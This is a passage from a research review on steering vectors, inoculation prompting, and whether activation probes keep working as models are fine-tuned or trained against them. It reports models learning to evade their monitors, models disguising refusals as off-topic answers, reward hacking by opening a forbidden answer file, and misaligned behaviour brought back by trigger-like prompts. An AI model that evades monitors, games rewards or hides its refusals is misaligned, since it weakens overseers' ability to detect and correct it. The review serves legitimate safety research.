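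Tang and colleagues ran each setting once and gave no confidence intervals, so the small changes for sycophancy could be chance. The fall in harmful compliance under hallucination steering is unlikely to be chance, because it is much larger and appeared in all three models. For the 14-billion-parameter model, they scaled the layer choice from the smaller Qwen and tested no alternatives, so another layer might work better.

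### Steering away from a trait that training should strengthen

These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, whereas Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, combined steering with DPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In one test, they replaced the answers to 5% of the prompts in the training sets to teach Llama-3.1-8B unwanted traits, such as a habit of mentioning goblins. Steering towards a trait during training substantially reduced how much of it the model learned.

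Bhalla and colleagues also tried the case c = −1. Some examples in a public preference dataset rewarded compliance with harmful requests, and they wanted the trained models to refuse more. They steered the models away from refusal while training on the preferred answers. Under the one-variable model, the weights should have offset the vector by becoming more inclined to refuse. But the method worked poorly, and the refusal vector had less effect on the trained model than before training. A vector recomputed from the trained model was also weaker, but by less. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that training bypassed the intervention.

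This could happen if training changes both w and how strongly later layers respond to the vector. If g measures that response, the output is w + gc. Suppose t = 1 and c = −1, and training starts at w = 0 and g = 1. Gradient descent with equal step sizes then raises w and lowers g at the same rate until w = 1 and g = 0. The trait now has strength 1 with the vector on or off, the same as after ordinary training. When c = 1, the output matches the data from the start, so neither w nor g changes. This extension is an inference from their results, but it would explain why steering prevents a trait more reliably than it strengthens one.

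It also suggests that if the shop's engineers leave the vector against flattery on during Sunday training, they may end up with a more flattering model, a less effective vector, or both. They could detect the first change by removing the vector, but to measure the second they would have to compare replies at several steering strengths before and after training, as Bhalla and colleagues did.

Bhalla and colleagues got better results by steering towards refusal on the rejected answers instead. Some of these answers were refusals, and the vector made those refusals more likely during training, so the models learned less compliance from the data. Models trained this way still responded well to the refusal vector. Adjusting the training objective directly using a score for the amount of refusal in each answer improved safety more consistently across models of 7 to 70 billion parameters.

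### Vector-steered policy optimisation

Steering can also help reinforcement learning find behaviour that a model rarely produces. In GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, the model writes several answers to a question, and training reinforces those with rewards above the group's average. If no answer in the group shows the wanted behaviour, training has no example of it to reinforce.

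Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VSPO*, short for vector-steered policy optimisation, steer the answers in a group by different amounts β, such as −0.3, −0.15, 0, 0.15 and 0.3. They then calculate

reward = task score + αβ

advantage = (reward − group mean)/group standard deviation

where α sets the importance of the behaviour and answers with a positive advantage become more likely. Suppose α = 1 and a correct answer scores 1. If all five answers are correct, the one with the strongest positive steering has a reward of 1.3 and an advantage of 1.41. If that answer is wrong and the others are correct, its reward falls to 0.3 and its advantage to −1.71. Training then makes it less likely even though it shows the most of the wanted behaviour.

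The model writes these answers with steering on, but the update applies to the model with steering off. Reinforcement learning theory gave no general prediction for this mismatch. In *VSPO*, the unsteered model learns to write what the steered model wrote, so the weights learn to reproduce the vector's effect instead of offsetting it. Whether training reproduces or offsets a vector's effect can therefore depend on whether the vector is on when the software calculates the update.

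Zhang and colleagues used steering while training Qwen3-4B on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, to explain its answers in an expert style. A judge's score for expertise rose from 26.3 to 64.3, and accuracy rose from 44.0% to 75.4%. GRPO with an added reward for style, but no steering, reached only 30.6 for expertise and 63.5% for accuracy. In another test, where prompts contained misleading claims about the right answer, the original model answered 23.6% of the questions correctly and the model trained with steering answered 64.2%.

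Zhang and colleagues used the same vector throughout training. When they applied it to later versions of the model, the answers became steadily more expert, which they take as evidence that the vector still worked. But the unsteered model was becoming more expert too, so it is unclear how much of the rise in scores came from the vector. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that a weak vector may not produce any useful answers for the model to learn from.

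### Inoculation prompting

An instruction can supply the offset c without access to the model's activations. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) added requests for bad behaviour to the training prompts and removed them afterwards. In one experiment, the training examples contained programs that passed a visible test by returning a fixed answer, a form of cheating called reward hacking. The added instruction asked for code that would work only on that test. When evaluated without this instruction, the models cheated less and wrote correct programs more often than models trained on the same answers with ordinary prompts.

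Their theory is almost identical to the one-variable model. If T₀ is the original model's level of a trait and c is the amount the instruction adds to it, the level after training, without the instruction, is

T₀ + k(t − T₀ − c)

where k measures how well the effect of training carries over when the instruction is absent. If k = 1, this equals t − c. They tested the equation by training GPT-4.1 mini on answers with two traits while the prompts requested only one. Across 32 measurements, k was usually close to 1, though somewhat lower for large effects.

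Wichers and colleagues also found a case that the one-variable model did not cover. When the training data were playful and brief and the prompts asked for brevity, the language model learned to be playful but not brief. When the data were empathetic and playful and the prompts asked for playfulness, it learned little of either trait, because asking for playful answers already makes them more empathetic too.

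An instruction works well only if it produces the unwanted behaviour. In four of the five settings tested, the correlation between how strongly an instruction produced the behaviour and how well it prevented the model from learning it was at least 0.57. Wording also mattered in ways that are hard to predict. In a test of sycophancy, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

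Inoculation prompting can also limit emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated tasks. In another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained on three such datasets with one general instruction to be malicious, which almost eliminated the wider misbehaviour. The model still learned the narrow behaviour. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar benefit for models that learned to reward hack when the prompts described hacking as acceptable. Training a model beforehand on documents that presented hacking as compatible with good behaviour did not give the same protection, even though the model then expressed that belief.

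Prompts and steering vectors differ in their effect on a trait that is already present. In the experiments by Grant and colleagues, a set of three prompts prevented a new trait about as well as steering with ε = 2. But when the model was already highly malicious, steering lowered the score by 61.0 points relative to ordinary further training, while the prompts lowered it by only 0.7. The one-variable model cannot explain this difference because it treats both methods as the same offset.

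The equation w + c = t implies that a trait will return if somebody restores the instruction. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that models that appeared safe after inoculation also misbehaved when a prompt merely resembled the training instruction, even if it had the opposite meaning. Training on the model's own answers, or on answers that included reasoning, reduced the effect but did not remove it. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that similarity between activations was better than similarity between texts at predicting which prompts would bring the behaviour back. A small test set with ordinary prompts could therefore miss the trait.

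Steering vectors add no words to the prompt, but the prompt can still affect the result. Grant and colleagues first trained and tested their models with the same general instruction. The model trained with ε = 2 had an evil score of 33.3 in that test but only 4.8 when they tested it with Qwen's default instruction, so the second test missed most of the malice that the first had detected.

Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, used weights to supply the offset instead. They trained one LoRA on the unwanted trait, froze it, kept it attached while they trained a second LoRA on the useful task, and then discarded the first. This worked in three settings where prompts could not reliably produce the unwanted trait, including one where the model refused to write hate speech. Preventative steering worked in two of the three. The simplest version of the adapter also left fewer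 and weaker unexpected triggers than inoculation prompting did. Across nine settings, however, methods that blocked more of the unwanted trait generally retained less of the wanted one, and the confidence intervals were too wide to establish how much the adapters improved on steering or prompts.

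## Experiments that leave a monitor in place while the model changes

To measure how well a monitor still works after a model changes, researchers fit a probe on one version of the model, freeze the probe and apply it to a later version. These experiments combine monitoring with training or weight compression, but not with steering or self-modification.

### Rotation, shifts and erasure

Suppose the online shop's probe scores each reply by how far its activation lies along one direction. In January, flattering replies centre on +1.5 and honest ones on −1.5, and individual replies scatter around their centre in every direction with a standard deviation of 1. The difference between two random scores then has a standard deviation of √2, so a flattering reply outscores an honest one with probability

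AUC = Φ(3/√2) ≈ 0.98

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z. Training then rotates the representation by an angle θ. The centres are still 3 apart, but only 3·cos θ of that distance lies along the old direction, so the frozen probe's AUC becomes Φ(3·cos θ/√2). A new probe fitted along the new direction still scores 0.98.

The table also gives false alarms, assuming that in January the engineers set the threshold so that 1% of honest replies exceeded it.

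| Change to the activations | Frozen probe's AUC | New probe's AUC | False alarms at the old threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1% |
| Rotation by 60° | 0.86 | 0.98 | 6% |
| Rotation by 90° | 0.50 | 0.98 | 20% |
| Every score rises by 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 9% |
| Both centres move to 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 20% |

The rotations and the shift are examples of drift, and the last row shows erasure. The frozen probe gives identical results after a 90° rotation and after erasure, so the engineer has to fit a new probe to tell which happened. The shift again leaves AUC unchanged, but the shop would get nine times as many false alarms.

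### Which updates make a probe stale

Duan tested frozen probes on Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each probe monitored for harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information or requests that a model should refuse. Duan fitted probes for each of these four tasks at six layers, on five samples of the training data, and then applied twelve updates to the models. Some quantised versions of Gemma were not available, which left 2,520 combinations. Duan counted a fall in AUC of at least 0.05 as a large drop.

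| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | Large drops | AUC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation (three families) | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 0.8–3.3% | 0% |
| LoRA, kept separate | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| LoRA on a quantised model (QLoRA) | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Engineers design quantisation to keep a model's outputs the same, and Duan suggests that this also preserves most of the geometry that probes rely on. Fine-tuning has no such constraint. Merging the LoRA weights into the model made almost no difference, so the probes went stale because of the training itself, not because of how the software applied the LoRA weights.

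Large drops occurred in 57% of cells for the privacy monitor, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for refusal. Some of the updates trained the models to remove personal information from text, which may have disturbed the activations that the privacy monitor reads. But training on refusals did little harm to the refusal monitor, so training a behaviour does not always degrade the monitor for it.

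Starting scores may also explain part of the gap. Before any update, the median AUC was 0.85 for privacy and 0.99 for refusal. In the rotation example, a turn of 40° would lower the privacy score by 0.06 and the refusal score by 0.02, so only the privacy probe would have a large drop. Duan measured median falls of 0.089 for privacy and 0.005 for refusal, which would correspond to turns of about 47° and 24°. On this rough calculation, the privacy representation moved further than the refusal representation, but the difference was smaller than the gap between 57% and 8% suggests.

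Much heavier training can do less damage to a probe. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, fitted probes for harmful requests on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Tsatsos then applied them to each model's chat version and to a version trained on 800,000 samples from a stronger reasoning model. The direction that separated unsafe from safe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°, but AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. This is consistent with the rotation example, in which a turn of 35° lowers an AUC of 0.98 only to 0.96. The size of the rotation did not predict which probes lost accuracy.

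The difference between these results may come from how the researchers read the activations. Duan used the last token of the prompt and all six layers, whereas Tsatsos averaged over the last eight tokens and used the layers that worked best. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim also averaged over tokens and chose the best layer, and AUC never changed by more than 0.006 across 18 tests. When they repeated some tests using only the last token, AUC fell by 0.048 in one case, although the chosen layer could change as well. If this explanation is right, a company could avoid much of the staleness by designing its probes differently.

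### Predicting which probes will fail

A company with many monitors may not have time to retest all of them after each update. Duan trained programs to predict how far a monitor's AUC would fall after an update, using information available beforehand, including the kind of update, the monitor, the layer, the probe's original accuracy and the distance between the two class centres. Duan compared these programs with lookup tables that gave the average fall in similar cases.

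The measure was Spearman correlation, which is 1 when the predicted order of the drops is perfect. For a family of updates absent from the training data, the best program reached 0.72 and the best table 0.58. For a model absent from the training data, the scores were 0.67 and 0.64, short of the 0.05 advantage Duan had set as the standard for success. The study had only two models, so a program could train on only one of them for this test. When Duan allowed 30% of the probes to be rechecked, using the predictions caught up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than the comparison methods did. Duan recommends using the predictions to decide which monitors to test first, but not to replace the tests.

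### Realignment without labels

Realignment leaves the probe alone and translates the new model's activations into the old model's coordinates. An engineer runs the same prompts through both models and fits a matrix A such that

A·h_new ≈ h_old

The frozen probe then reads A·h_new. In the rotation example, A would rotate the activations back by 60°. The prompts need no labels, because the method only has to match each activation to its counterpart.

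Duan tested realignment on 216 cells. In 105 the probe was not stale enough to need repair, and realignment repaired the other 111. Privacy probes had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUC and returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. When Duan paired activations from different prompts, the probes got much worse, so the repair depended on a real correspondence between the models. Duan defined repair leniently, requiring a probe only to regain half of the lost AUC or return above 0.70. A probe that fell from 0.95 to 0.65 and returned to 0.71 would have counted. But the privacy results far exceeded this minimum, and new probes fitted to the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the loss in 42 cells.

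In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found the same pattern in small transformers trained on artificial stories. The accuracy of probes for facts about a story, such as where it took place, fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. An affine map (a matrix plus a constant shift), fitted on about 7,000 pairs of activations, restored it in all nine cases tested, including some with separately trained copies of the model. Rotation alone recovered only about half of the lost accuracy. Nearly full recovery also required stretching or skewing the activations along 16 to 64 directions, so the rotation example is too simple for these models.

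### False alarms after an update

A repair that restores the ranking can leave the threshold wrong. Shire and Kim froze both the probe and a threshold set for 1% false alarms, then tested them on 16 public updates of models with up to 9 billion parameters. False alarms at least doubled in 10 of the 18 tests and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case, turning the base version of Mistral-7B into a chat model raised the false alarm rate from 1.0% to 15.1%, while AUC fell by only 0.006. An update from one chat version of Mistral to the next had the opposite effect, and the share of harmful prompts detected dropped from 74% to 37%. Under Duan's criteria, which use AUC, none of these probes would have counted as stale.

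Eight of the eleven failures occurred in the first nine tests, where most of the updates turned base models into chat models. The other three occurred in the remaining nine tests, which Shire and Kim chose by a rule fixed in advance. The two groups also differed in how the models received their prompts, so the kind of update may not explain the difference in failures.

In a separate experiment, Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B with LoRA. Training on safety data moved the false-alarm rate further from its target than training on general instructions did. The average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was more than five times as large. The error was largest after 25 steps, the shortest training they tried. Their measurements suggest that safety training moved ordinary prompts towards the side that the probe classifies as harmful. A brief attempt to make a model safer could therefore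 cause its safety monitor to raise many more false alarms.

Realignment did not reliably solve this problem. The false-alarm rate remained off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests with ridge regression, a common fitting method, and in 13 with a method that allows only rotations and reflections. Shire and Kim got better results by running 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the new model and choosing a new threshold that 1% of them exceeded. In the nine tests where they report this repair, the average rate returned to within 2% of its target.

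Resetting the threshold requires no new labels and no copy of the old model, but it does not always restore detection. For the Mistral chat model, the probe detected 40% of harmful prompts before the update and 35% after the reset. The stored prompts also need protection. If someone slips ten carefully chosen harmful prompts into the 1,000 stored ones, the reset probe flags fewer than 2% of harmful requests.

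### Why the information often survives

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning mostly reuses features a model already has. To find these features, they trained sparse autoencoders, networks that learn a dictionary of directions, here 65,536, and describe each activation with a small number of them, here 100. Dictionaries learned from base models described the activations of chat models only 7–9% less accurately, and most of that loss was due to the change from web text to conversations.

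The base and chat models used this shared dictionary differently. Galichin and colleagues found that only 10–50% of the active features were the same on tokens where the two models' activations differed substantially. For each version of Gemma-2-2B, they then listed the 64 features that responded most specifically to harmful requests. The two lists shared only five features. Removing a direction built from the chat model's list reduced the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, while using the base model's list reduced it only to about 70%.

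A direction can also stay the same while the prompts that activate it change, which the rotation example leaves out. A monitor built on the base model's features for harmful requests could therefore miss the features the chat model uses to refuse. The evidence is incomplete, however, because even 64 features reproduced the known refusal direction with a cosine similarity of only 0.51.

Most measurements with newly fitted probes indicate that the information survives. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports that probes for truth made fewer errors on the post-trained versions of OLMo-3 than on the base model, at both 7 and 32 billion parameters. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports a less favourable result. During reinforcement learning on code, a frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the score of probes refitted at each checkpoint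 fell to 0.792. Refitting therefore recovered about half of the loss, compared with the 98% that Duan found after LoRA training. The refitted probes' decline could mean that some information was lost, or only that a linear probe could no longer read it.

### Training a model to stay readable

Dingeto also found cases that realignment could not fix. In one experiment, training pulled a model's activations towards versions reconstructed from written explanations of them. New probes then failed as well, but the model predicted text as accurately as before, so monitoring text quality alone would not have revealed the erasure.

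Dingeto's proposed remedy, called RECAP, trains the model to keep chosen content readable. It attaches small linear predictors to one layer and adds their errors to the usual training loss:

total loss = text-prediction loss + w × predictors' loss

The weight w sets how much readability counts. The predictors learn from facts outside the model, such as whether a word appeared in the preceding text. This matters because training a model on a monitor's own judgements could teach it to fool the monitor.

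On Pythia-160M, a model with 160 million parameters, the predictors tracked 64 common words. New probes, separate from the predictors used in training, reached an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 on an ordinary model. The text-prediction loss rose by 0.010 nats (95% confidence interval −0.015 to 0.034), so the model gave the correct next token about 1% less probability on average, though the true increase in loss could be zero. With 512 words, the loss rose by 0.14 to 0.20 nats and the correct token got 13–18% less probability, so keeping more content readable can make the model substantially worse at predicting text.

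Readability did not last without continued training with the predictors. When Dingeto removed them and fine-tuned the model normally, the AUC of new probes fell from about 0.99 to 0.84 within 250 steps. After 2,000 steps it was 0.80, close to the 0.78 of an ordinary model. Applying the predictors at every tenth step kept the AUC at about 0.87.

RECAP protects only the content that engineers choose in advance. Probes for words they had not chosen did no better than probes on an ordinary model. For the shop, the engineers would need reliable labels for flattery throughout training, but Dingeto tested only simple facts about text. The model could also store readable information without using it. When Dingeto replaced the readable activations, the model's behaviour barely changed.

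### How cheap the repair is

There is good evidence that realignment can restore a probe's ranking with little effort after one ordinary fine-tuning run on a small model. Duan's models had at most 7 billion parameters and Dingeto's were much smaller. Neither study tested realignment after reinforcement learning from human feedback or after months of weekly updates. Shire and Kim report that another 2026 study, *Fighting the Drift*, followed probes through supervised, preference and reinforcement-learning stages. Realignment recovered much of the lost accuracy, but sometimes did worse than refitting the probe or leaving it frozen.

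Realignment also requires the old model's activations. The shop could save them in January for a fixed set of prompts, then run the same prompts through the model every Monday. If it kept only the previous week's activations, it would have to chain the weekly maps together, and errors could build up. None of these studies tested such a chain.

Refitting the probe may be just as easy when it reads only the customer's message. A harmful request stays harmful whichever model receives it, so the engineers can reuse the old labels without access to the old model. The shop's probe is harder to refit because it checks the model's own replies. The engineers could feed January's labelled replies to the new model, but those replies might not include the ways it has since learned to flatter.

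Another kind of probe needs only the new model. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos describe each activation by its angles to the activations of several hundred fixed examples, called anchors. If training rotates all the activations together, these angles don't change, so a frozen probe that uses them still works. Shifting all the activations by the same amount does change the angles. In their tests, these probes lost less accuracy after model updates than ordinary probes did. The probes also worked when moved to different models, but less well. With the best method for choosing a source probe, the AUC for detecting unsafe answers on one dataset was 0.86, compared with 0.95 for probes trained on the target model.

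All these repairs assume that training did not optimize the model against the monitor. Using a probe as a training signal can break this assumption by rewarding drift. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), harmful answers moved across a frozen probe's boundary and the probe stopped flagging them, even though a new probe could still have separated them from harmless ones.

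### Drift as a warning

Drift can also help show that training has gone wrong. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) used it to look for emergent misalignment. They wanted a check that took less work than asking the model many questions at every checkpoint (a copy saved partway through training).

They first found seven directions in the original model by the difference-of-means method, for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (acceptance of correction), sycophancy and confidence. At each checkpoint they ran 115 neutral prompts, averaged the activations and calculated, for each direction d,

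drift = d·(average activation now) − d·(average activation before training)

A random forest, which combines many decision trees, predicted the rate of misaligned answers from the seven values, and a prediction above 6% triggered a warning. Nghiem and colleagues calibrated the forest separately for each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, then tested it on 468 checkpoints from new datasets. The forest missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and flagged 5 of 251 safe ones (2.0%), with an AUC of 0.989. A version with seven random directions missed 44% of the dangerous checkpoints, and one based on the training loss missed 47%.

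Total drift alone would be a poor warning of misalignment. Nghiem and colleagues trained models on the same questions about extreme sports, with dangerous answers in some runs and harmless ones in others. In Llama, harmless training caused 72% as much drift as dangerous training, but less than 0.5% of the model's answers afterward were misaligned. The forest could usually distinguish the two kinds of training because the seven directions moved in different proportions.

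The method rarely gives advance warning. In four of the 24 dangerous runs, the warning came before misbehaviour passed 6%. It came at the same checkpoint in 16 runs and later in the other four. The method's main benefit is that full behavioural tests can wait until they are needed.

The drift monitor can become outdated. When Nghiem and colleagues applied a forest calibrated on the smaller models to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, it missed every dangerous checkpoint. Recalibration reduced the misses to 16%, but it requires new training runs with behavioural tests. The method also failed on models that were already misaligned when training began, and recalibration only partly fixed this. This could matter for the shop, which starts each Sunday from the previous week's model. If its engineers measured drift only from one Sunday to the next, the model could become steadily more flattering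 without triggering the alarm in any week. They would need to keep January's model as the reference and to have checked that it was sound.

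## Experiments that train a model against its own monitor

In the experiments with frozen probes, the monitor only read the model. A company can also put the monitor's score into the training objective. Suppose the online shop's engineers change the Sunday reward to

reward = customer's rating − 2ŷ

where ŷ is the probe's score for flattery. An honest reply with a rating of 3 and a score of 0.1 earns 2.8. A flattering reply with a rating of 4 and a score of 0.9 earns 2.2, so training now favours honesty. But a flattering reply that the probe scored at 0.1 would earn 3.8, more than either. The new reward makes flattery costly only when the probe detects it.

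This is a case of Goodhart's law, which Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, state as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Before the change, a fall in the probe's score was evidence that the model flattered less. Afterwards, the score can fall because the model flatters less or because the probe no longer measures flattery, and the engineers can't tell which from the score alone. Ordinary fine-tuning can also make a probe less accurate, but only as a side effect, whereas here the loss of accuracy can raise the reward.

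### Probe-guided fine-tuning

In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, researchers used probes as the only signal for improving a model's behaviour. At each step the model writes answers, the probe scores every token, and training adjusts LoRA weights to lower the scores. The score is z = w·h + b, where h is the activation, and a positive z means harmful or dishonest. The loss is

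loss = average over tokens of max(0, 1 + z) + β·KL

The first term is a hinge loss averaged over tokens. A token contributes nothing once its score is −1 or lower, so training doesn't keep lowering scores that are already well within the safe range. For example, three tokens with scores of 2, −0.5 and −1.5 contribute 3, 0.5 and 0, for an average of 1.17.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the trained model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original model's. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical, and about 0.51 when the original model gives each of two words a probability of 0.5 and the trained model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The researchers calculated it only on ordinary requests, so this anchor protects the model's general abilities but leaves its answers to harmful requests free to change. They set β to 4 or 16, depending on the model.

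In the harmfulness experiments, the researchers trained Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which has no built-in moderation, and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct that no longer refused requests. They fitted the probes on 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers from a public dataset, then trained each model for up to 50 steps with 16 prompts per step. In the honesty experiments, they trained Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, for up to 30 steps.

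They compared frozen probes with two kinds that they kept refitting. After every training step, they fitted a continuously updated probe further from its current weights and a retrained probe from scratch. They used the same labelled answers throughout, but with activations from the current model. The probe is the fast variable in Borkar's sense, because a single updated probe gets 2,000 fitting steps for each step of the model. The researchers also tried a group of 16 probes that read nonlinear features, with the group raising a flag if any one probe does.

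### Frozen and refitted probes

The frozen probes stopped being informative, as their part of the loss fell to zero while the models' harmfulness scores stayed above 0.40 in every run. Refitting the probes changed the models' behaviour. The table gives scores on 40 harmful requests that the researchers had not used for training or for choosing which checkpoint to test. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher scores mean the answers gave more usable help.

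| Probes during training | Mistral, one probe | Mistral, 16 probes | Llama, one probe | Llama, 16 probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Frozen | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Continuously updated | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Retrained | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.22 |

Every model trained with refitted probes did much better than every model trained with frozen ones. Smaller differences in the table are unreliable, because two evaluations of the Llama model with one updated probe, on the same 40 requests, gave 0.22 and 0.35. All tested checkpoints kept at least 95% of the original model's average score on general knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. DPO with 750 pairs of answers reduced harmfulness to 0.15 in Mistral but only to 0.52 in Llama.

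The researchers measured honesty with MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model contradicts its stated beliefs under pressure. With continuously updated probes, the share of honest answers rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe, 0.70 with the 16 nonlinear probes and 0.75 with a group of linear ones. The researchers picked the best checkpoint using the same 100 prompts used for these scores, which probably overstates the gains a little. The differences between the three kinds of probe may be due to chance.

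They then fitted new linear probes to the finished models. For harmfulness, the new probes reached an AUC of 0.85 to 0.90 after training with updated probes, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 on the original models. For dishonesty, they reached 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99. New probes worked about as well on the models trained with frozen probes.

This check has two limits. The researchers tested the new probes mainly on answers from existing datasets, and a probe that detects harm in those answers may not detect it in the trained model's own. The honesty monitor was also weak on MASK, the benchmark where honesty improved. A probe fitted on other examples of lying reached an AUC of only 0.73 there before training, and 0.69 to 0.72 afterwards.

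### Harmful requests treated as harmless ones

When a user asked the trained Llama model for a tutorial on making a bomb, it said that a "bomb" in cooking is an exceptionally tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Many of the trained models' answers similarly reinterpreted the request or pretended to comply with something useless, such as a program missing its important parts. A large share of the answers, especially from Mistral, were broken text. At most 1% were explicit refusals.

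If the goal is to withhold dangerous help, the training mostly worked, and the models refused at most 6% of a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. But the loss penalises certain activations without specifying a good answer, so an unrelated recipe satisfies it as well as a clear refusal does, and the user never learns that the model has declined. A response can also score low on harmfulness and still be bad. One trained model called a request about pushing someone towards suicide a "wonderful topic" before it listed ways to support the person. In the shop, a customer who asks whether the warranty covers a dropped phone might get a cheerful paragraph about phone cases, which doesn't answer the question but contains no flattery for the probe to detect.

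The results are therefore weak evidence that the models learned to recognise harmful requests and decline them. In another reply about cooking, a newly fitted probe still gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". The model may have detected the harmful meaning and avoided it, or the probe may be responding only to the word itself.

The honesty experiment did not have this problem. Qwen stayed on topic and challenged false premises, such as when a user demanded an article proving that the Tyrannosaurus rex never existed. This is possibly because Qwen could already answer these questions honestly when users didn't press it, so training only had to make an existing behaviour more common. The other two models had lost the tendency to refuse or had hardly learned it.

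The reduction in harmfulness was also easy to undo. The researchers fine-tuned four of the trained Llama models on 400 ordinary, harmless conversations. The harmfulness score rose from 0.09 to 0.83 in one model and from 0.08 to 0.91 in another. The score for the standard Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had its usual safety training, barely changed (0.11 to 0.12). The probe-guided training may have made only a small change to the weights, which further training overwrote, but the researchers did not test this. To preserve the reduction, a company that retrains its model every week would have to include the probe in the training objective each time.

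### Training through the probe or on its score

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, repeated the harmfulness experiment and checked what happened to the original probe. They work at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools and wants to use them to shape training, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. They point out that a score can affect a model by two routes. If π(u) is the probability that the model writes reply u, and z is the reply's score, the gradient of the average score is the average of

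z·∇log π(u) + ∇z

The first term changes which replies the model writes, as in ordinary policy-gradient training. The second changes the activations for a given reply, so the same text gets a different score. Probe-guided fine-tuning sends gradients through the probe, so it uses the second term. If the software treats the score as a plain number, without passing gradients through it, only the first term remains.

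Fel and colleagues compared training through an updated probe with training on a reward based on a frozen copy of the original model. They scored the copy's activations along a difference-of-means direction for harmfulness as it read each reply. The harmfulness scores below and those in the previous table come from different sets of requests.

| Training | Harmfulness (Mistral / Llama) | AUC of original probe | Harmless requests answered |
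|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 / 0.71 | 0.87 / 0.87 | 98% / 98% |
| Through an updated probe | 0.16 / 0.19 | 0.64 / 0.52 | 98% / 90% |
| Reward from a frozen copy | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.84 / 0.85 | 80% / 86% |

After training through the probe, a new linear probe recovered an AUC of 0.84 to 0.86, which agrees with the earlier study. Engineers could therefore still monitor the model if they could fit a new probe, but their existing one was close to useless. How the probe's score is used in training seems to matter more than the choice of probe, because the original probe kept an AUC of 0.84 to 0.86 when its score served only as a reward. Each setting had one run.

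Longer training made both methods worse in different ways. After 400 updates through the probe, the original probe's AUC on Mistral was 0.30, so it ranked harmful answers below harmless ones more often than not. With the frozen copy, the answers eventually turned into long moralising passages or repeated refusals, which scored as harmless but were useless.

A monitor can also fail while behaviour improves. In another experiment, Fel and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.5-9B on arithmetic puzzles. The model had to write a calculation that reached a target number, but the prompt gave only a range for the target and told the model not to open a file containing the exact number. Without a penalty, the share of attempts that opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. Every version with a penalty from a probe on the model's activations nearly eliminated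 these attempts, and the models solved 96–98% of the puzzles honestly. When gradients went through the probe, its accuracy fell from 98% to 57%, close to guessing. When the probe's score was used only as a reward, its accuracy stayed at 87–90%. New probes reached 97–98% in all cases.

Fel and colleagues' work on sycophancy is closest to the shop's problem. DPO makes the OLMo 3 model more sycophantic, even though a language model judge found signs of sycophancy in fewer than 1% of the training examples. Removing suspicious examples therefore did little. They instead penalised the influence of a sycophancy direction on the model's preference for one answer over another. Sycophancy stayed near its pre-DPO level, and the model kept most of the benefits of the training. The AUC of the original direction fell from 0.981 to 0.931, while a new probe still separated the classes perfectly.

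Using a probe's score only as a reward does not guarantee that the probe stays reliable. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) penalised Qwen3-4B in this way, and the probe's readings drifted in many runs. Their training ran for up to 400 steps on tasks where cheating earned a high reward, so the pressure on the probe may have been stronger.

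### Using a detector to label preferences

A detector can also influence training indirectly, when its scores are used to choose which of two answers is preferred. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) had Gemma-3-1B write five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments. They then trained with DPO, using the reply to each comment with the lowest probe score as the preferred answer and the one with the highest as the rejected answer. For comparison, they also chose pairs using a separate classifier that read only the text.

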